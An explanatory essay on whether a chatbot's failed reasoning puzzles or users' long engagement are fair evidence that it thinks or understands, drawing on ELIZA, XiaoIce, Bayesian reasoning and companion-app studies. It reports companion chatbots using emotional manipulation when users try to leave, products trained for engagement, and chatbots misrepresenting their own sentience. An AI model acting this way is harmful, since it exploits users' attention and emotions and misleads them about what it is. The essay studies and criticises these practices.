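# Whether a chatbot's failure to show reasoning is a fair test of its thinking

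## The question, the terms and how evidence is weighed

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. People were arguing about whether such a program could think before anyone had built one. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person. People who judge today's chatbots mostly rely on two kinds of evidence: how a chatbot does on problems that call for reasoning, and how people respond to it, especially how long they keep talking. Critics hold that failure on these problems shows there is no thinking behind the fluent text, and that long conversations show only what the user needs.

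Suppose two colleagues, Ruth and Daniel, use the same chatbot. Ruth asks it a riddle, "What is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns?" It answers "a sugar cube" and defends the answer line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. Ruth concludes that the chatbot does not think. Daniel has talked to it every evening for five months, mostly about his father's illness, and finds that it follows what he means better than most people do. He thinks Ruth is making too much of one silly answer.

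The people in this example are invented, but the sugar cube answer is adapted from a real model's response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, prints it next to an answer from another model that got to the coffee bean. The report describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that the same system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. The best results have since improved a good deal. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model that scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. Failure on an easy task is therefore weaker grounds for a general judgement about a model than about a person, whose abilities tend to be correlated.

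### How a chatbot produces a reply

Most chatbots today run on a language model, a program trained to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, rather than looking up a reply in a stored table. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the trained model as an approximation to how language continues, given what came before.

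To produce text, the program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the question of who first walked on the Moon. The model outputs "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most likely continuation of the text, and it doesn't search a database of facts. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same riddle can yield a sugar cube one time and a coffee bean the next. Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample of it, and Ruth has only one sample.

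At this stage the model continues text of any kind. To make it converse, developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's preferences between rival replies. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the conversational manner is not a separate layer. The weights then stay fixed while people use the product, so Daniel's chatbot has not got to know him by changing, as a friend would. Only text carries over from one evening to the next, either as earlier conversation fed back in or as notes the product stores separately.

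Reasoning models go through one more kind of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to get models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. This chain of thought is ordinary generated text. The model that answered "coffee bean" was of this type. In its chain of thought, it went through the riddle line by line, proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and chose the bean. The model that answered "sugar cube" gave that answer in its opening words, so it generated every later token from text that already named the sugar cube as the solution.

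In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) give a structural explanation for why writing more text first should help a model get the answer right. A single pass through the network performs a fixed amount of sequential computation, however hard the question is. That suits a problem with a short, known series of operations, but not one where each step depends on the result of the last and the number of steps can't be known in advance. Writing out steps gets around this limit because each token becomes input to the next pass, so the model can store a partial result in the text and build on it for as long as the problem requires. They cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that, in an idealised setting, a model allowed a given number of written steps can simulate any computation of that many steps. For testing purposes, a model that must answer at once is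 therefore close to being a different system from the same model with room to write.

Some of a chatbot's processing never appears as text. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of Astra's architecture, a method that passes the model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that this does not by itself suppress written reasoning, since ordinary layers also do unseen computation before each token, though a model that makes more passes may need to write less. Separate experiments test whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

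### What counts as reasoning

Ruth and Daniel could agree on all of this and still mean different things by "reasoning", because the word has several meanings in the literature. As a neutral starting point, reasoning is reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that support it. The dispute is over which processes fit that definition.

The AI industry uses "reasoning" in its weakest sense. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) documents that in technical writing, the word often means only producing intermediate text before the solution. In that sense, "reasoning model" describes an output format, and the label doesn't settle Ruth's question.

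*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) defends a broad definition of reasoning, under which any process that reliably reaches supported conclusions can qualify. It defines reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and says this ability can be purely behavioural. On this view, a system that imitates how people think aloud, tests the resulting lines of thought and corrects itself is doing a kind of reasoning. Kempt and Lavie concede that this kind is brittle, since one wrong step can carry through to the answer. They also think critics compare it with the wrong humans, because most people rely on habit and experience most of the time and do not reason like Aristotle or Newton.

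Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more narrowly, as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what has been found so far. A procedure that always runs for five steps would not count, however good its answers.

A more demanding standard is to judge the reasoning steps themselves. *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025) defines reasoning as selecting rules and applying them to prior beliefs and current evidence. A step is valid only if it results from applying a rule exactly, and a valid step is sound if its premises are also true. A right answer doesn't show that the steps were valid or sound, because it could have come from memory or a lucky guess. Lawrence and Maasch call a system that talks like a reasoner but lacks valid internal machinery a "reasoning zombie". They think imperfect reasoning zombies already exist, but don't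 try to determine which current models qualify. They also accept that validity doesn't depend on how the rules are chosen. A program that picked its rules at random and applied each one exactly would be reasoning validly, though it might never reach a useful conclusion.

On the strictest view, statistical regularity alone does not count as reasoning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes text up to some maximum length and returns a probability distribution over the next token. To respect logic, the function would have to meet two conditions. If *t*(*x*) is a rewording of a text *x* that preserves its logic, the distributions following the two should differ by no more than a small amount ε. And if *y* follows from *x* by a rule of logic, the function should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ, with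 δ small. Training enforces neither condition. It rewards matching the training text, so the model picks up logical patterns only to the extent that the text contains them. Højer would call the result "inference", in the statistician's sense, and keep "reasoning" for logical and systematic thinking. Floridi and colleagues reach a similar verdict about abduction, the step from an effect to a likely cause (the lawn is wet, so it probably rained). In their view, models produce text that looks like abduction because the people who wrote the training text reasoned that way.

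The coffee-bean answer shows how much these definitions differ. It meets Kempt and Lavie's definition and appears to meet the search definition too, since the model proposed candidates and stopped when one fitted. It fails on validity because one printed step gets the inference backwards. That step says the pencil and the candle fit well because height and drowning have no part in how people make or use them, which is a reason to reject both. The answer also fails Højer's definition, and would have failed it even if every step had been flawless. A pocket calculator, by contrast, applies its rules exactly, but hardly anyone would say that it thinks.

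If next-token prediction disqualifies the chatbot, as Højer holds, then Ruth's riddle was irrelevant, because the verdict would have been the same had the chatbot answered "a coffee bean". Højer cites experiments in which models violate logical consistency, and both ε and δ are measurable in principle, but he holds that measuring them would only illustrate how stable the function is. Anyone who wants a failed test to count against a chatbot needs a definition on which a pass would have counted in its favour. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro objects similarly that in Floridi's earlier work the definition of intelligence and the description of the model together entail the conclusion before any test. Gilestro adds that a training objective does not describe everything the trained system does. Neurons only pass on electrochemical signals, and nobody infers from this that brains do not reason.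 That reply seems right, but it only rebuts a bad argument against machine reasoning and does not give a good argument for it.

### Understanding and feeling

Daniel, however, said the chatbot follows what he means, which is a claim about understanding. To understand words or problems is to grasp what they are about, as opposed to handling their form alone. Philosophers disagree about what that requires, but understanding and reasoning can each occur without the other. Kempt and Lavie note that people often work through a problem with shortcuts they have learned to use without grasping the principles behind them. And someone who hears "the kettle is boiling" understands it at once, without intermediate steps. Lawrence and Maasch say they are not arguing that reasoning implies understanding or consciousness.

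The word "comprehension" can mislead here, because Nwadike and colleagues use it for associations between tokens that survive paraphrase. Their example is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy should go if he wants to be where the people are. A system can pick the right option using only the link between "people" and "populated areas". It could have any amount of comprehension in this sense and still lack what Daniel credits it with.

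Conscious feeling is also distinct from reasoning. A dog can feel pain without being able to solve a riddle. Gilestro argues that one can consistently credit language models with intelligence while remaining agnostic about whether they have any experience, and the same is true of reasoning. Neither Ruth's evidence nor Daniel's is suited to showing whether machines feel anything.

### Weighing a failure and a conversation

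A test can fail a system that has the ability (a miss) or pass one that lacks it (a false alarm). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a human example of a miss: a child may fail a test of whether she can tell that someone else holds a false belief only because she does not understand the question's wording. A question that Nwadike and colleagues quote from a widely used benchmark can produce false alarms. It asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and a model that has stored the definition will get it right without reasoning. The question can also produce misses, because a person who has never met the term cannot work it out by reasoning.

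How much a result should move anyone depends on both kinds of error together, and the likelihood ratio combines them. It is the probability of the evidence if the system has the ability, divided by its probability if the system lacks it. The rule for using it is a form of Bayes' theorem:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Floridi and colleagues give Bayes' theorem in its more familiar form, where the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence given that hypothesis. Dividing the expression for "it has the ability" by the one for "it does not" gives the odds version. Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, and odds of 1 to 3 are 25%.

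The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real chatbot. Each row starts from even odds that the chatbot has the ability being tested, which is reasoning in the puzzle rows and understanding in the last row.

| Evidence | Probability if the system has the ability | Probability if it lacks it | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
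| Fails a puzzle | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Passes the same puzzle | 70% | 10% | 7 | about 88% |
| Fails a puzzle whose format trips up reasoners | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | about 49% |
| User stays for months | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | about 55% |

In the top row, Ruth has a real argument. A reasoner would fail this puzzle 30% of the time and a non-reasoner 90% of the time, so failure is three times as likely without reasoning. A single failure therefore lowers the probability that the chatbot reasons from 50% to 25%, which is a substantial drop but still leaves a one-in-four chance that Ruth is wrong.

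Now suppose something about the format makes reasoners fail 85% of the time. Perhaps the chatbot had to answer immediately, with no room to write. Ruth sees the same failure, but it now lowers the probability only slightly, to about 49%. The size of the drop depends on how often a *reasoner* would have failed, and Ruth cannot tell that from the wrong answer.

Daniel's evidence is weak for a related reason. People stay with chatbots for many reasons, and most of them would apply whether or not the chatbot understood the user. If 60% of users would stay with a chatbot that understands them and 50% would stay with one that does not, his staying raises the probability of understanding from an even chance to only about 55%.

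The starting probability, or prior, also matters. After Ruth's failure in the top row, someone who began at 90% would end up at 75%, and someone who began at 10% would end up below 4%. They could accept every figure in the table and still disagree. Gilestro suggests basing the prior on what is known about the mechanism, including the architecture, the training and the internal representations that researchers can recover, and taking the likelihood from behaviour. If the same model had been found in an extraterrestrial probe, with no record of how it was made, Gilestro expects that many readers would start from a higher probability of intelligence than they give the real one. Gilestro accepts that the training history is evidence, but leaves open how much weight it should keep as other kinds of evidence come in.

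Ruth could easily collect more failures, but they may add little evidence. If she collected ten, multiplying by one third for each would give odds of 1 to 59,049, or a probability of reasoning below 0.002%. That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that once we assume the system reasons, or that it does not, one failure does not make the next more likely. Ten riddles put to a chatbot that has to answer immediately do not meet that condition. If the lack of room to write caused the first failure, it will probably cause the other nine, whether or not the system reasons, so each later failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In the extreme case, a system that fails one of the riddles fails them all. The probability of ten failures is then the same as the probability of one, 30% if the system reasons and 90% if it does not, and the probability that it reasons stays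 at 25%.

Counting one cause ten times can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If ten failures in the bad format are treated as independent, the probability falls to about 36%, when the correct figure could be as high as 49%. Daniel could make the same mistake. If he counted his five months as ten separate fortnights, each with a ratio of 1.2, he would reach 86%, although whatever brought him back in the first fortnight probably brought him back in the rest. Ruth would learn more from giving the chatbot one new riddle with room to write before it answers than from giving it nine more in the old format.

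## What the length of a conversation measures

Daniel has no wrong answer to try again, so he cannot improve his evidence the way Ruth can. His evidence is that he kept the conversation going and came back for more. Critics think people persist about as often with a chatbot that does not understand them as with one that does. On this view, people stay because they need company, a chance to think aloud, or something else the program can provide just by not getting in the way. The core of this critique came from the man who built the first famous chatbot, and it is nearly as old as chatbots themselves.

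### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s for people to use from a typewriter connected to a distant computer. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explains the program in enough detail that a reader could do its work by hand.

The program reads a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Every keyword has decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into parts, and each of these has reassembly rules, which build a reply out of the parts. Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". The keyword "you" leads to the decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words. This rule cuts the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), in which 3 stands for the third part. The program puts "hate"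 in that slot and prints "What makes you think I hate you".

The program doesn't use the meaning of "hate". It would turn "It seems you love and hate me" into "What makes you think I love and hate you", and a made-up verb would work equally well. Weizenbaum compares the program to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and, wanting to seem interested, asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" If a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints either a remark with no content or something it built from an earlier sentence.

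A script is a set of keywords and rules. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. That assumption maintains the patient's sense of being heard. The patient then protects this impression by crediting the other party with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability", all of which, in Weizenbaum's analysis, come from the patient.

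In a second paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum writes that one of DOCTOR's main aims was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant hiding its misunderstandings. Both papers print a conversation in which a woman talks about her boyfriend and her father. It reads smoothly, but every reply except the last responds only to the sentence just before it, so the reader supplies any thread connecting the exchanges. Users were also told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role. When they stepped out of it, the replies quickly got worse.

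The same paper includes the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. She may only have wanted privacy, as people do when they write in a diary, which nobody thinks understands them. Either way, the anecdote shows that a person can be thoroughly engaged in a conversation with a program that rearranges her own sentences without understanding them, though it can't show how common this is.

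Weizenbaum's point was about what users contribute, and the critique adds that they contribute it because they need to. Both claims are about the user, so neither accounts for a company that tries to make conversations longer.

### Length becomes a score

By 2018 some developers were treating length as the measure of success. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, argued that the Turing test was the wrong way to judge a chatbot meant for emotional connection. They proposed instead conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns between the chatbot and the user in one sitting. They expected a web search to take one turn, a personal assistant one to three, and a system for jobs such as travel planning three to seven, while a social chatbot should average ten or more.

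Their example was XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. In one exchange that they present as good design, a user asks XiaoIce what time it is. The system has the answer but first replies with something else to extend the chat. It gives the time at the end and then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, explain how Microsoft optimised the system for the average number of turns per session. This average rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the sixth. The longest session they report from China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. Microsoft introduced a 30-minute timeout to force users to take breaks for their health.

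Zhou and colleagues also describe a "time-sharing test" that they wanted XiaoIce to pass. People divide their time between human and machine companions, and a machine counts as "empathetic" if a person enjoys its company. The judge in Turing's test tries to find out which party is the machine, but here the user can know that from the start.

The number of turns in a conversation cannot stand in for understanding. Conversations between humans averaged 9 turns in Zhou and colleagues' user study, while conversations with XiaoIce reached an average of 23. If turns measured understanding, XiaoIce would have understood people more than twice as well as other people did. Zhou and colleagues don't claim this. They treat the average as a measure of willingness to spend time with the system, but it is hard to interpret even for that purpose. It reached 23 in 2016 and was still 23 in 2018, although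 Microsoft had meanwhile added a neural network for generating replies and new models of users' emotions. They attribute this to the many practical skills XiaoIce had also gained, which shorten sessions by getting things done quickly. If they are right, the average stayed the same while the system improved at both conversation and practical tasks.

Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams that began in 2016, set the goal of a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation that people would rate at least 4 out of 5. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 2018 entrants' conversations with the public had an average rating of 3.61 and a median length of 2 minutes 18 seconds. In the finals, one person talked to the system while three judges independently decided when the conversation had stopped being coherent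 and engaging. The clock stopped once a majority of the judges wanted to end it. Because the judges decided whether the conversation should continue, the user's own needs mattered less.

Fang (2019), in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, compared length with user ratings for 41,076 conversations with Sounding Board, which won the first Alexa Prize. The correlation between the number of turns and the rating was 0.15, so length accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because users apply the rating scale differently. Even so, a measure so weakly related to whether people liked the conversation can hardly be a good guide to whether the system understood them.

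Fang also found that better-rated conversations had slightly more turns in which users showed no interest in the material (a correlation of 0.03). As a share of all turns, however, these turns correlated with lower ratings (−0.17). The two results differ because longer conversations contain more turns of every kind.

In one of Fang's transcripts, a user says that the best part of a Superman film was when he met somebody, whose name the speech recogniser transcribes as "Lewis Leah", probably for Lois Lane. The system replies "Interesting" and moves on to the film's directors. Fang comments that it continues as if it had understood, which DOCTOR also did.

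### Products designed to keep people talking

Newer chatbots can learn from their users what keeps a conversation going. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and states that the company optimised these models for engagement. Most of the training signal came from paid annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta also trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a given reply, and used its predictions to help select training examples.

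Meta then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. "Breadth" measured how regularly people used the characters at all, and "depth" measured how much active users engaged with them. Seven of eight versions beat their predecessors, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Better understanding may have contributed to these gains. Over the whole project, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and people may well stay longer with a character that does what they asked. But engagement figures can't distinguish this effect from that of a more appealing manner.

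Training a model for engagement can also reduce engagement. In the one version that failed, Meta had pushed the model too hard towards replies that its reward model scored highly, and depth fell by 2.9%. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained models to earn "love" reactions from users. These reactions became more common, most of all in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but the most aggressively trained model began to end conversations unnecessarily. A model can therefore get better at being liked while getting worse at keeping a conversation going.

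The best evidence on design comes from what happens when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges and then send a farewell, 200 times in each app. Five of the apps together answered 374 of 1,000 farewells with emotional manipulation, such as guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or a description of physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did this in none of its 200 conversations.

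They then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. The companion replied with one of six fixed messages, and the person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral farewell, people stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even when its message described grabbing the user by the arm, they stayed 63 seconds.

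People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained the extra time after the "one more thing" message, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the others. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one participant who responded to repeated pleas by reassuring the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

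This experiment matters more for Daniel's case than any comparison between products, because the chatbot was the same in all six groups until the goodbye, and so was any understanding it had. One scripted sentence made people stay six times as long. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so the effect did not depend on building up a relationship first. The extra time was short, though, and nobody has shown that such a trick could keep someone talking for five months.

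Other studies point to the chatbot's manner as a factor. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user by directly adjusting the model's internal state. People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions scored 5.83 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future. The effect was largest at moderate settings. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations, including some from users who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to run longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its own sentience. The chat-log findings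 are correlations, and someone who already intends to talk for a long time may be more likely to bring up romance.

The critique therefore needs amending, because persistence reflects what the developer wanted as well as what the user needs. The people who stayed to say again that they were leaving did not need anything from the chatbot. This makes persistence weaker evidence of understanding than the critique alone would suggest, and it gets weaker as products get better at keeping people. Daniel's staying had an illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.2. If a company found features that keep nearly everyone, so that 90% of users would stay with a chatbot that understands them and 88% with one that does not, the ratio would drop to 1.02. Staying would then raise an even chance of understanding to only about 51%.

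### Whether the illusion wears out

Zhou and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that a chatbot can prolong a conversation with bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but they expect few people to return to a system that does this. They therefore averaged turns per session over one to six months, long enough in their view for such replies to lower the average more than they raise it. Weizenbaum made a related concession about ELIZA. He wrote that users explain away an odd reply, and may even think better of their partner for it, but do not defend the illusion of being understood "against all odds". Once the explanations become too strained, they decide that the partner was not so clever after all.

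Both points are sound, so five months of conversation does rule out systems whose failures Daniel would have kept noticing. He would have given up on DOCTOR within a week, because he would not have stayed in the role of a patient. But almost any current chatbot can keep to a subject and reply sensibly to a worried son, so meeting this minimum standard does little to separate chatbots that understand from those that don't, if there are any of each.

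Manipulation also doesn't reliably reduce the time people spend with an app. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the farewell exchanges and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the neutral message scored 46, the arm-grabbing message 74 and a plea not to leave 70. The "one more thing" message, which had kept people longest, scored 43, statistically no different from neutral. These people were imagining a single exchange, though, and might feel differently after the fiftieth.

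"Long-term engagement" covers several quantities that don't always change together. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a test in which a new version of a chatbot raised the share of users who came back the next day by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who came back within a week by 2.6 points. The total time users spent in conversation did not change. Someone who takes persistence as a sign of understanding would conclude from the return rates that the new version understood people better, but from the conversation time that it understood them about as well as before.

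People can also return to something almost every day for reasons unrelated to being understood. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Both groups kept it up for an average of 6.6 days a week. Participants were paid, with bonuses for regular use, which probably explains much of their persistence. They also hadn't gone looking for a companion, so the study is weak evidence of how long someone like Daniel would stay.

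### Staying for company and staying for work

The conversations discussed so far were mostly held for their own sake. When people use a chatbot to get something done, a long conversation can be a bad sign. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a shopping assistant whose developers defined success as the number of rounds in a session. They changed the assistant to ask more questions before recommending anything, and in a test on real customers the conversations got longer. Purchases rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Extra questions waste a shopper's time unless they lead to a better choice, and the test did not show that they led to better choices.

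Weizenbaum had already built a program for useful work. His 1967 paper describes a later ELIZA script that did arithmetic with objects. A user explained how to find the areas of circles and spheres, then gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area. The program asked whether to assume that the ball was a circle. When the user said no, it suggested a sphere, and when the user said yes, it printed the correct area. After the user later stated that a globe was a sphere, the program computed the globe's area without asking. It also told the user when it could not handle a sentence. Weizenbaum designed this script to reveal misunderstandings, unlike DOCTOR, which had hidden them.

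He also offered a test of understanding, though he denied that any such test could be rigorous. We feel understood when the other party asks relevant questions and eventually answers ours or solves our problem. By that standard, he thought, the new programs did understand what people told them. Many philosophers would require more than this, but a conversation can fail this test, and the failure would show up in the answer, whatever the user needed.

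Suppose Daniel's sister uses the same chatbot to write appeals to their father's health insurer and sees whether the insurer pays each one. She would stop if the appeals kept failing, so her months of use depend on results in a way that his do not. Say 60% of people in her position would stay with a chatbot that could do the job and 10% with one that could not. Her staying then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise an even chance that the chatbot can write successful appeals to about 86%. People also rely on spreadsheets for years because they get the sums right, so showing that the chatbot understands would take a further argument about how it gets its results.

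For both kinds of use, a person's staying is no evidence that a system understands if they would have stayed with one they knew did not. They would presumably also have stayed with such a system without knowing what it was. The word-game players did stay for their three weeks with a system they knew did not understand, and most of the people who wanted to hear the "one more thing" very likely would have too. Weizenbaum's secretary had seen the program being built and still wanted the room to herself. One XiaoIce user, up late waiting for a delayed train, told it that she knew it was a bot and was glad of it anyway. Her case is less clear, because a person can know that she is talking to a machine and still believe that it understands her.

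A "no" proves less than a "yes", because the check can rule evidence out but cannot show that the remaining evidence is good. Daniel might say that he would feel foolish confiding in something that understood nothing, and would have stopped long ago had he known. That shows how much his belief matters to him, but the belief would have kept him talking even if it were false, as it did for people who thought DOCTOR was listening.

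A "no" raises the question of what would have exposed the system. For Daniel's sister, it would have been a rejected appeal. Daniel would have to look through the conversations for places where a reply that missed his meaning would have stood out. Perhaps he said one evening that his father was "doing better", in a week when the doctors had stopped treatment, and the chatbot asked whether he meant that his father was no longer in pain. A stock reply about good news would have been an obvious mistake. A few exchanges like that would be better evidence than the five months of conversation.

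## Why people credit chatbots with understanding, and what their judgement is worth

Daniel's own opinion is one more piece of evidence. He has read every reply for five months, and he thinks the chatbot understands him. A judgement that a system has some mental ability or state is called an attribution. Daniel's attribution could be better evidence than his staying with the chatbot, because an opinion about understanding ought to depend on what the replies were like. But if he would have formed the same opinion of a chatbot that didn't understand him at all, it adds nothing to the evidence from his staying for five months.

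### How readily people see minds

People need very little prompting to see a mind at work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the psychology of this habit. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described one shape as chasing another, or a shape as afraid. Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, explains such reactions by arguing that mistaking a predator for a wind-blown bush can be fatal, while the opposite mistake only wastes a little time. Evolution would then favour people who rarely miss a real agent, even if they often see one that isn't there. That account is hard to test, but if it is right, the impression of a mind is weak evidence that one is present, because people so often have it when there is none.

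Fluent language is a much stronger cue than a moving triangle, since until recently only people could produce it at length. Freire and colleagues call the impression it creates "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They warn that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it. They also say that the term doesn't make every attribution mistaken, and they are right, since people also see faces that are really there.

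People seem to credit a chatbot with understanding according to how well it keeps up a sensible conversation. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever observe that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance may only produce a stronger illusion. Both points can be true, because people's judgements don't show how closely conversational skill is tied to understanding.

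### Loneliness, use and attribution

The critics think Daniel credits the chatbot with understanding because he needs to be understood. This is a more specific explanation than a general tendency to see minds in things.

Survey results are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI companionship affects people's social lives, or something else explains the link. Ratings of these relationships also varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.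 Chatbots may work less well in Polish, but a gap that large is probably partly due to people's expectations.

An earlier survey, by Colombatto and Fleming in 2024, asked about attribution directly. People who used ChatGPT more tended to attribute more experience to it, meaning an inner life of feelings and sensations. Attributing experience to a chatbot is a stronger claim than Daniel's. The correlation has the same weakness as Gallup's, because using the chatbot may have convinced people, or people already inclined to see a mind in it may have used it more.

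Suppose a survey found that the loneliest users were also the most convinced that their chatbot understood them. Loneliness might have led them to see understanding in the chatbot. Or heavy use might have caused both the loneliness and the conviction, by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends and by giving the chatbot more chances to impress them. A single survey would show the same correlation either way. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to measure loneliness before use begins, or control either loneliness or use.

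Guingrich and Graziano measured people's desire for company on the first day of their three-week Replika trial, before participants knew which group they were in. Participants rated statements such as "I want or need company right now". In later surveys, those assigned to Replika rated it on 22 items covering experience, agency, consciousness and likeness to a human. People with a stronger desire to connect tended to attribute more of these qualities to it. Because they reported this desire before using Replika, and the researchers decided who would use it, using Replika can't have produced both the initial desire and the attributions. The result doesn't show that the desire caused the attributions, because people who want company may differ from others in further ways. For example, they may be more trusting, or may tell the chatbot more and get more personal replies.

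Only an experiment that changes people's need for social connection can deal with that problem. In *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*, Epley and colleagues (2008) measured how lonely people were in one study, then ran two experiments that made some participants feel lonely. According to Guingrich and Graziano, one experiment did this by telling participants they were the type to end up alone. Across the three studies, lonelier people tended to see more humanlike qualities in nonhuman things, such as gadgets and animals, or to believe more strongly in religious agents such as God. Further results suggested that not every bad mood has this effect.

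This is the best evidence that need can cause attribution, but it predates modern chatbots. A pet or a gadget gives people little to judge by, so their needs can easily influence their judgement. A chatbot gives them thousands of sentences. Need might matter less with so much other evidence, or it might matter more because the sentences are warm and address the user directly. Researchers could test this by inducing loneliness in people and then having them judge a chatbot.

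The word "lonely" may also be too crude. Guingrich and Graziano point out that chronic loneliness can make people distrust others and stop seeking contact. They cite a 2016 study by Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci in which anxiety about close relationships predicted attribution better than loneliness did. Daniel might have plenty of friends and still badly want someone to talk to about his father at eleven at night.

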